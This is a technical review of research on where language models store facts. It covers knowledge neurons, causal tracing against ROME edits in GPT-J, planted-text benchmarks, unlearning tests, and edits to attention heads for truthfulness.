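If the method detects stored facts, it should give different results when there is no fact to find. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and scored BERT's neurons for their effect on the correct word.

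The method found neurons for grammatical number as readily as it had found neurons for capitals. It identified one neuron for every combination of a noun with *these* or *those*, and another for 93 per cent of the combinations with *this* and 75 per cent with *that*. It identified neither neuron for the opposite number. When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, the probability of plural words fell and that of most singular words rose. The changes extended to words that weren't used in the search, such as *several*, *both* and *every*.

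Grammar looked about as localised as facts by Dai and colleagues' measures. Niu and colleagues kept only neurons identified in a minimum share of prompts, and set that minimum so that two to five neurons remained. The average minimum ranged from 62 to 78 per cent for six grammatical patterns and from 52 to 81 per cent for six kinds of fact. The neurons for both were in the top layers.

This weakens the original claim because the second filter was supposed to remove neurons that deal with grammar, and the method's success with facts had seemed to show that the remaining neurons held knowledge. Evidently the method finds neurons that affect whichever word the experimenter asks about, regardless of what makes the model likely to produce that word. It may still find fact neurons when the target is a fact, just as it finds grammar neurons when the target is grammar. But other evidence is needed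 to show that a given neuron holds a fact and not, say, a tendency for two words to occur together.

Niu and colleagues found signs of such tendencies. Switching off the plural neuron also made *scattered* less likely. *Scattered* is grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. They concluded that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which often resemble facts or rules of grammar but don't match either exactly.

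The interventions also changed fewer answers than the shifts in probability might suggest. On four sets of sentences, switching off the number neurons reduced accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. The largest drop was from 100 to 94.8 per cent. The rest of the model usually still picked the right word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by other researchers in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A neuron can thus have a measurable effect as one of several contributors to an answer, without being where the answer is decided.

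Niu and colleagues also tried ROME on grammar. They edited GPT-2 XL to write *is* after "The authors near the taxi drivers", but the model still wrote *are* after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had associated *is* with one subject without changing the rule of agreement.

A small test on GPT-2 Small raises a related doubt. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, scored the neurons in the model's last layer on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was *Paris*, *Jupiter* or *Au* (the symbol for gold). Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common function words, and that the fact itself comes from earlier attention heads.

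The test shows that a high score can single out a neuron that affects nearly every answer. It doesn't directly refute Dai and colleagues, because it covers only one layer of a different model. Listing the top 20 neurons for each prompt is also a much looser selection than keeping four neurons that survive a filter across paraphrases. Balogh leaves open whether the same holds in BERT.

### One fact, several wordings

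The second filter depends on the assumption that different wordings of a fact activate the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they selected neurons separately for every wording. They then calculated a consistency score by dividing the number of neurons selected for at least two wordings by the number selected for at least one. For example, if the neurons selected for three wordings are A and B, B and C, and D and E, only one of the five neurons, B, is selected more than once, so the score is 0.2.

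With a fixed threshold for the score, three different methods of selecting neurons all classed 42 per cent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 per cent in LLaMA3-8b. These shares depend on the threshold, so the scores themselves are more informative. In LLaMA3-8b, even the facts classed as consistent averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, and the others averaged 0.03. Most neurons were selected for only one wording of a fact.

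The selection methods could be noisy, picking different neurons each time from a larger group that serves every wording. To test this, Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons selected for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the two scores were 0.28 and 0.30. If the neurons had all served every wording, the erasure should have carried over to the other wordings for both kinds of fact.

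Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once raised the inconsistent facts' score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 105 per cent. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are associated with queries rather than with facts, and that attention determines which neurons a given query activates. On this view, a filter that keeps only the neurons shared across wordings can discard many of those the model uses for each one.

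The evidence for stable neurons is better for people and places than for facts about them. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* searched seven newer models for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to prompts about the same entity, whatever the prompt asks. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the top neurons for 200 entities were in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same across most misspellings and variants of his name.

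For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the neuron substantially impaired recall about that entity without destabilising the model. In the Obama example, the experimenters suppressed the neuron by multiplying its activation by −3, which reverses its sign and triples its size. Recall about Obama fell to about 12 per cent of its original level, while recall about Donald Trump hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron than setting the activation to zero would give, because a large reversed signal could do damage that the neuron's absence would not.

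The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the name in a question with *X*, gave *X* the average internal vector of many entities, and switched on one entity's neurons. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five words for 63.3 per cent of 109 questions that it could answer with the real name. With another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8 per cent. The researchers chose the strength separately for each entity, which may inflate the result. For about half the entities tested, a single neuron was enough. Since the same neuron works for several questions about Obama, it probably helps the model identify whom the question is about, and later components supply facts such as his wife's name or his birthplace. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

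### Planting text at a known location

Nobody knows where BERT or Qwen stores a fact, so there was no way to check in these experiments whether the selected neurons were the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made such a check possible by planting text in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, too late for the models to have seen them in training. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked a small random set of neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly.

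They then compared five ways of finding the planted neurons. The simplest, Activations, uses how strongly neurons respond. IG is a version of Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients that scales all the neurons in a layer together, so a neuron's score no longer equals the effect of switching off that neuron alone. Zero-Out measures that effect by switching off one neuron at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts it doesn't need. Both learn a mask over many neurons at once that keeps as few as possible while preserving the text.

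All five methods did far better than chance. Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1 per cent of the neurons, then used each method to select 0.5 per cent. Hard Concrete found more than 80 per cent of the planted neurons in three of the four models, while random selection would find about 0.5 per cent of them. Slimming was a close second, followed by Zero-Out and IG, with Activations last.

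Text that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as postal addresses and Bible verses, had no known location to compare with, so Chang and colleagues used a second benchmark based on deletion. They switched off the neurons that a method had selected for one passage, then measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. With the same neurons off, they also measured accuracy on other memorised passages, which ideally should not change. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they switched off 0.5 per cent of neurons in every layer but the first.

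| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 2.8B, target passage | Pythia 2.8B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −53.2 | −10.5 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −45.1 | −7.0 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 | −25.9 | −2.5 |
| IG | −40.8 | −3.4 | −30.3 | −2.1 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −25.5 | −6.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

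Deletion shares some of the circularity of Dai and colleagues' suppression test, since it favours methods that look for neurons whose removal matters. But the two benchmarks ranked the methods in much the same order, and the planted text independently supports that ranking. IG erased less of the target than the pruning methods but did the least damage to other passages.

The methods that best erased a passage also selected neurons that other passages needed. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, removing the neurons Hard Concrete selected lowered the score on the target passage by 57.7 points and on the other passages by 14.7. The damage often affected related passages. Erasing one address often harmed other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way. Chang and colleagues point out that the methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts,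 in which case no method could isolate a single passage.

Chang and colleagues also switched off many more than four neurons. In GPT-2 XL, they switched off 0.5 per cent of the neurons in 47 layers, or about 1,500, and some of the passage still remained. Switching off the same number within a single layer generally erased much less, except in layer 1, where removing neurons harmed every passage. These figures don't transfer directly to the Dublin example, because a memorised passage is a long string of words, whereas a fact can take many forms.

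### From planted text to ordinary facts

If a method can't find a sentence that experimenters planted in a known location, there is little reason to trust it to find facts the network learned in ordinary training. Success is harder to interpret, because planting guarantees that the sentence is stored in a small part of the network, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary training stores facts that way.

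Planting also differs from ordinary training in ways that may make the search easier. The model learns one sentence in one wording, while everything outside the chosen neurons stays frozen. In ordinary training, a fact appears in many wordings among billions of other words, and every weight can change. Chang and colleagues add that some of the chosen neurons may contribute nothing to the planted sentence, in which case the list of neurons the search is meant to find would be partly wrong. The chosen neurons also rely on the frozen network's existing language processing to produce the sentence.

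The kind of text may matter too. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) trains small models on repeated children's stories and on stories followed by random tokens, and cautions that the random strings may be less representative of the documents language models memorise. Chang and colleagues' definitions are natural sentences, so they avoid this problem.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information under conditions closer to ordinary training. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of normal text and personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The details appeared in many forms, including articles, forum posts and questions with answers. The researchers divided the invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of most of the model's weights. Text about a group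 could change only that group's weights, while normal text could change all the model's weights.

They used these models to test methods meant to make a model forget, and measured whether the methods changed the planted weights more than other weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of change than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance level. SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers without first looking for a location, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. AlphaEdit, from the ROME family, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules, scored no higher. A simple method that was given the list of planted weights and changed only those scored 0.915.

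On the output tests, however, SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method with the list. This is a direct counterexample to premise 3, which infers a location from a changed output. The experimenters knew which weights they had put the information in, and SimNPO suppressed it with changes that barely distinguished those weights from the rest.

The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the treated models on other people's details, then asked each model 200 times about every person it was supposed to have forgotten. The model in which only the planted weights had changed leaked the fewest email addresses. The SimNPO model leaked more, and the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked large parts of the list. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO limited leaks as well as changing only the planted weights did.

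## Tracing and editing compared for 652 facts in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues found that the results of tracing and editing agreed when averaged across facts, but they needn't agree for individual facts. Suppose tracing places the Space Needle's city near layer 6 and the Colosseum's near layer 18. If an edit works by overwriting what a layer stores, edits should work better at layer 6 for the first fact and at layer 18 for the second.

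In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completes correctly, since otherwise there would be nothing to locate. ROME and MEMIT normally edit this model within layers 4 to 9 (Meng and colleagues count from zero and call them 3 to 8). Tracing placed many of the 652 facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

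### Two scores for each fact

To trace a fact, Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. For each layer, they took the largest effect at any token and expressed it as a fraction of the damage the noise had done:

fractional tracing effect = (P∗(h) − P∗) / (P − P∗)

P, P∗ and P∗(h) are again the probabilities of the right answer in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. An effect of 1 means full recovery. GPT-J gives *Seattle* a probability of 0.923 on a clean prompt about the Space Needle and 0.001 when the prompt is corrupted with noise. If restoring five MLP outputs raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

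The second score measures how well an edit worked. Let Q be the probability of the new, false object before the edit and Q′ its probability afterwards. Then

rewrite score = (Q′ − Q) / (1 − Q)

If an edit raises the probability of *Paris* from 0.02 to 0.98, it achieves 0.96 of a possible increase of 0.98, for a score of about 0.98. Hase and colleagues edited every fact with ROME at nine layers, from the first to the last, and compared the tracing and editing scores at each layer.

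### Layer against tracing effect

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13. Facts with a stronger trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to predict an edit's score and reported R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. Predicting from the layer alone, which amounts to guessing the average score for that layer, gave an R² of 0.947. Predicting from the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both, with a separate slope for tracing at each layer, gave 0.948, or 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

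The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions, with ten layers restored together instead of five, and with tracing effects measured only at the subject's last token. It also held when Hase and colleagues replaced tracing with a test that set MLP outputs to zero in a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

The prediction might have failed because facts are spread across so many layers that an edit at any layer hits part of the fact. To check this, Hase and colleagues picked out the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The prediction should have been easiest to confirm for these facts, but it failed for them too, since adding the trace raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

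### Four altered editing tasks

Writing in a new fact may not require finding the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other tasks that resemble tracing more closely or seem to depend more on where the fact is stored. In their example, the original task edits the model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain. Tracing Reversal edits the model to give whatever answer it gave when noise was added to the university's name. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of *Spain*, and Fact Amplification raises it. Fact Forcing adds noise to the name, as in tracing, and edits the model to answer *Spain* anyway.

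They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table gives R² for ROME and for fine-tuning five layers, which can be exactly the layers that the trace restored.

| Task | ROME: layer | ROME: layer and trace | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: layer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
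| Fact Erasure | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Tracing was no more useful for erasing facts than for overwriting them, the original task. This is the most surprising result, because erasing a fact would seem to depend more on knowing its location.

Fact Forcing was the only task with a clear positive relationship, and only with fine-tuning. The trace explained about 3 percentage points more of the variation than the layer alone, the largest gain for any task and method. This figure slightly understates the trace's usefulness, because the layer left only 36.6 per cent of the variation unexplained and the trace accounted for about 9 per cent of that remainder. Even so, ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better for this task.

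Hase and colleagues also compared the tasks to work out where the relationship came from. The choice of target answer made little difference, and neither did raising or lowering its probability, which leaves the noise as the source. The trace helps to predict an edit's success when the edit, like the restored state, has to make up for information that noise destroyed. Ordinary questions contain no such noise, so this one positive result is weak evidence that tracing finds what an edit has to change in normal use.

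### When almost every edit succeeds

The R² of 0.947 probably reflects a single layer, so it is weaker evidence that the choice of layer matters than it seems. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. ROME changes what an MLP layer adds at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention head remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt, so edits there could hardly have worked. If edits averaged 0.98 at eight layers and zero at the ninth, and varied around those averages by 0.073, the typical error that Hase and colleagues report for predictions from the layer, then the layer would account for 94.7 per cent of the variation, the same as the published figure.

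Nearly all the edits at layer 6 succeeded, with an average score of 99 per cent, which weakens the evidence from the headline correlation of −0.13. Facts could be stored in very different places without their scores differing. The negative sign also means little, because the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006 when Hase and colleagues used the ROME paper's original measures, which aren't rescaled.

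Other checks by Hase and colleagues answer much of this objection. Scores on reworded prompts vary far more, and the choice of layer accounts for only 27.9 per cent of that variation. Adding the trace raised the figure only to 30.3 per cent. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, it rose from 1.1 to 1.5 per cent. When they edited by fine-tuning a single layer, the choice of layer left about a quarter of the variation in rewrite scores unexplained, and the trace accounted for almost none of that quarter. When they averaged all three scores for ROME, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers, so following the trace wouldn't have produced better edits overall.

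Newer experiments with harder edits support the same conclusion. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all facts. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, editing each fact at its own best layer produced the new answer with 100 per cent accuracy, and using the single layer did so with 98.7 per cent, so locating each fact could improve accuracy very little. Edits fail more often on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. The table gives the accuracy there, including for a layer chosen by causal tracing.

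| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

Editing the layer chosen by tracing scored 14 to 17 points worse than editing the best single layer. Choosing the best layer for each fact would gain at most 6 to 8 points over using one good layer throughout. The first column is an upper limit because choosing the best layer after seeing the results also takes advantage of luck. In a separate comparison, Datta and colleagues found that traced layers did better than layers chosen at random, so averaged traces do contain some information about where to edit.

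How much the location of an edit seems to matter can depend on the test. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits to Gemma3, which handles both text and images, at the last three layers, at layers chosen by tracing, and at layers chosen separately for each input. The choice made little difference on the edited prompts, where all three succeeded 95 to 96 per cent of the time. It made more difference on a finer-grained test of generalisation, where the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three 70.9.

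### How stable is a trace?

The mismatch could also arise because causal tracing locates facts incorrectly. If so, its failure to predict edit success doesn't show whether edits work where facts are actually stored.

There are good reasons to doubt that a trace can identify a single layer. Zhang and Nanda also restored several layers of GPT-2 XL together. With three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. When they restored the middle layers one at a time, the peak was weak. The larger effect therefore applies to the whole block of layers. The layers may jointly do something that none does alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them.

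The width of the block can move the peak as well as raise it. Hase and colleagues noticed that with blocks of ten, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. The result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below it. This favours layer 5. With narrower blocks, some facts that had peaked at layer 5 peaked nearer to layer 1, and something similar happened at the other end of the network.

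The result of a trace also depends on how the experimenter measures the answer. Zhang and Nanda compared two measures: the probability of the right answer, and the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one before it turns scores into probabilities. With swapped subjects, MLP effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

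Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise disrupts the network's normal working by testing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in *Mary*. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that copy the answer normally give Mary 58 per cent of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second *John* with *Mary*, these heads attended to John in much the same way. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between Mary (26 per cent) and John (21 per cent). Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention fully repaired the answer after the swap, but only about half repaired it after noise. A component can therefore look less important than it is because the noise has also damaged the components that depend on it.

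Phrasing matters too. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL using three wordings:

- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" led to layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" led to layer 20.

For the Space Needle, one wording led to layer 18 and two others to layer 14. These are a few hand-picked cases, and Benz and colleagues caution that the variation needs proper study and note that the results stayed within a similar region of the network. But if a fact were stored in one layer, rewording the question shouldn't move the result this far. It seems more likely that different wordings use the same group of layers in different ways.

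Further training can also move the peak. According to *Moir* (2026), training a Qwen3 model to follow instructions shifted its average peak from layer 8 to layer 14. The model might have begun retrieving facts in later layers, or its computation might have responded differently to noise. The trace alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Unreliable measurements make a real correlation look weaker, so errors in the traces could explain some of the mismatch in GPT-J. The phrasing problem matters less here because Hase and colleagues traced each fact and measured its rewrite score on the same prompt. If a trace shows where the model gets its answer to that prompt, it should help predict how well edits work on that prompt, even if another wording would have pointed to a different layer.

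Editing results can also differ from tracing results when several methods of locating facts agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing with two other methods in LLaDA and Dream. One multiplies each MLP output by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with it, and the other sets blocks of MLP outputs to zero. All three gave similar profiles across layers, and the other two methods' rank correlations with tracing were between 0.90 and 0.98. The researchers then measured how well edits worked at each group of four layers. In LLaDA, the editing results closely followed the traced profile, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where all three methods found little effect.

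The noise doesn't seem to explain the traced region in these two models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* repeats the tracing with the subject hidden behind mask tokens, which the models see constantly in training, and still places the lookup of facts in early MLP layers. So the mismatch between Dream's edits and its traced layers is unlikely to be just an error in tracing. However, these comparisons use averages, which match very closely in LLaDA. Unlike the GPT-J study, they don't test whether tracing and editing match for individual facts.

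### Why an edit can work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. The first is that tracing measures where restored states bring the answer back in a run that has lost information about the subject, whereas editing depends on where a change can best alter the answer in a run that has lost nothing. In that intact run, the other layers still supply *Seattle*, and the edit has to outweigh them. ROME's optimiser searches for a vector that does so, so the edited layer need not have contributed much before the edit. The vector may even work through a dormant pathway, a possibility that other researchers have worked out mathematically.

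The second explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, though only some of them do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information written at one layer may override what five or ten others add. ROME would then succeed at layer 6 for a fact that GPT-J retrieves at layer 18, because layer 6 can store the fact even though training didn't put it there.

Hase and colleagues point out a difficulty with this, because later layers need suitable input from earlier ones. They cite research in which arbitrarily reordering the layers badly damaged a transformer. Meng and colleagues had used a more favourable finding about reordering to argue that any middle layer could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues left the question open.

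*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* provides some evidence for the second explanation. It tests which layers have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. For example, the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" should lead to *German*. The researchers pass the vector for Merkel through only a few selected layers. At the skipped layers, they insert states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is *English*. If the model still answers *German*, it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

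In their example, the vector could go directly from the input to layer 4, and then to layer 8, without changing the answer. Going directly to layer 5 produced *English*. The search always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, so it finds one short path rather than all of them. When the researchers let it continue past the layer where the answer normally becomes available, they found at least one other sufficient set of layers for most facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. These were generally longer and went deeper into the network.

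This shows that more than one set of layers can turn a name into the same fact, which makes it less puzzling that edits succeed in so many places. The researchers think the unedited model normally uses the shorter, earlier path. They found the other paths only by feeding layers input they wouldn't ordinarily receive, so the experiment doesn't show that the unedited model uses those paths. The experiment also changes activations rather than weights, so it is indirect evidence about where a new fact can be written into the weights.

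### Using an edit to confirm a location

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a proposed location does not show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether an edit elsewhere would work as well. In GPT-J, edits elsewhere usually did work as well, so a successful edit was little evidence for the traced layer.

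A rough calculation shows how weakly a successful edit supports the claim that the edited layer stores the fact. Suppose edits succeed 99 per cent of the time at layers that store the fact and 97 per cent of the time at layers that don't. A success then favours storage by odds of only 99 to 97, so someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the layer stored the fact should raise that to 50.5 per cent. An edit provides real support only if the same kind of edit would probably fail at the wrong location.

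None of this refutes the traced location. Hase and colleagues regard tracing as informative about which representations carry facts. They also credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but they add that nobody had yet tested this advantage fact by fact, the way they had tested layers. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters. Other ways of locating facts have since proved more useful than tracing for choosing where to edit.

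Some newer studies do find that traced locations make better editing sites, but they compare groups of facts or positions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with higher average tracing effects. For text, layers chosen from the subject's last word worked better than those chosen from its first, and the reverse held for speech. This resembles the agreement Meng and colleagues found, but individual facts could still differ from the overall pattern.

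The strongest case for following a trace comes from knowledge of rules. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each written as a formula, a description and a worked example with numbers. One edit changes the geometric mean of *a* and *b* from √(*ab*) to √(*a* + *b*), so that the mean of 16 and 9 becomes 5. In GPT-J, the traces peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. The traces for worked examples also peaked later in three newer models.

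Wang and colleagues then edited the formulas and descriptions in the early layers and the worked examples in the middle ones. In Qwen2-7B, the edited model applied the new rule correctly to numbers in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50.6 per cent when all three edits were made in the same standard range of layers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 40.4 and 35.5 per cent. The benefit appeared only in this harder test. Success on the edited prompts hardly changed, and in Qwen2-7B it fell by about one point.

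These gains are evidence that a trace can help to choose where to edit, at least when different kinds of knowledge peak in clearly different layers. But the edits may also have worked better because putting them in two separate ranges keeps them from interfering with each other, wherever those ranges are. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their traced layers with two ranges chosen at random, or with the same two ranges swapped.

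## Editing randomly chosen attention heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch tested whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behavior is located. They compared edits at sites selected by a localization method with edits at random sites. They studied truthfulness, a general tendency in a model's answers, and edited attention heads instead of MLP layers.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads while the model generates its answer. Li, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They ran a model on 5,918 question-answer pairs and recorded each head's output at the last token. They then trained a probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, the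 probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best one classified 83.3 per cent of held-out pairs correctly.

Li and colleagues kept the heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they took the head's average output on true answers and subtracted its average output on false ones. Adding the resulting vectors at one layer changes the residual stream from *r* to

*r*′ = *r* + α Σ Wₕθₕ

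where θₕ is the vector for head *h*, scaled by how much that head's output normally varies in that direction, and Wₕ is the matrix that projects the head's output into the residual stream. The constant α sets the strength of the intervention, and θₕ is zero for every head that wasn't selected.

A model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. ITI raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. In LLaMA-7B, it raised the score from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, compared with 31.2 for random directions and 35.4 for intervening on all heads at once. Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play an outsized role, but they did not claim to understand the mechanism. Researchers still rank heads this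 way. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), for example, applies a ranking of "truthful heads" from the language model Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model built on Vicuna.

Wang and Veitch repeated the intervention on 16 selected heads of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 (Li and colleagues had settled on 48 for LLaMA-7B), then on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like the evidence missing from the GPT-J experiments, since the edit worked at the proposed location and mostly failed elsewhere.

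### Finding the best edit at a location

However, the comparison favours the selected heads. Wang and Veitch point out that the same activations determine both which heads are selected and which vectors are added. If a probe can't distinguish true answers from false ones at some head, the head's average outputs for the two are probably similar, and the difference between them may be mostly noise. Adding that difference will have little effect, even if a better vector at the same head would have made the model truthful. Wang and Veitch therefore argue that a location should be judged by the best possible edit there.

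To search for that edit, they used IPO, a method for training a model to prefer some answers to others. Each training example contains a question, a truthful answer *y*⁺ and a false answer *y*⁻. If π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and π the probability after the edit, training minimises the sum over all examples of

[ log( (π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) / (π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

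The paper prints this as a maximisation, but the aim is to minimise the squared gap. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the model towards the truthful answer, and τ sets how far it should shift. With τ at 0.5, the target is 1. An edit could reach it, for example, by doubling the probability of the truthful answer and cutting that of the false one by about 26 per cent. Because the target is finite, training doesn't keep pushing the two probabilities apart, which helps to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

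The edit itself takes this form at each layer:

*r*′ = *r* + ⟨*a*, *o*⟩ Σ Wₕbₕ

Here *o* is the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, joined end to end, and *a* is a trained vector of the same length. Their inner product ⟨*a*, *o*⟩ sets the strength of the edit, replacing ITI's constant α, and the trained vectors bₕ replace the θₕ. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by fixing bₕ at zero for all the others.

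The same change can be written as a rank-one weight edit like ROME's, applied to the layer's output matrix, with *a* as the key. Unlike in ROME, training sets *a* as well as the vectors that the edit writes.

### Sixteen random heads, then one

As an upper benchmark, Wang and Veitch trained an update that could change the output of every head. They call this aligning the full model, though it changes only the attention output matrices, not the MLP layers. The resulting model was both truthful and informative, far more so than with ITI. Intervening on all heads had earlier worked less well than intervening on a few, evidently because the vectors used were simple.

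Optimised edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as this benchmark. Optimised edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though the simple vectors had looked ineffective at those same random sets. The success at the selected heads is therefore weaker evidence for the location than it would seem on its own.

Editing sixteen heads at once might give the optimiser too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also edited single heads. They chose 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit for each. Five of the edits matched the benchmark, and none of those five heads had a highly accurate probe.

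If that proportion held throughout the model, about 210 of the 1,024 heads would each be enough on their own, although a sample of 24 is consistent with any number from about 70 to 430. If truthfulness did belong to one head, and an edit there was certain to work, a successful edit would narrow the search from 1,024 heads to about 210, which is some evidence of the location but far from enough to identify it.

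The other 19 heads did less well, so the choice of head matters. Wang and Veitch do not report single-head edits at the heads with the best probes. Such edits might have succeeded more often than one time in five.

### How local is an edit through one head?

The single-head edit changes the output of only one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of every head in the layer. In a toy layer with two heads that each output one number, if the outputs are (2, 1) and *a* is (0.5, 1), the strength is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the edit changes only the second head and *b* is 3, that head's output goes from 1 to 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If the first head had output −2 instead of 2, the strength would be 0.5 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 0, and the second head's output would stay at 1.

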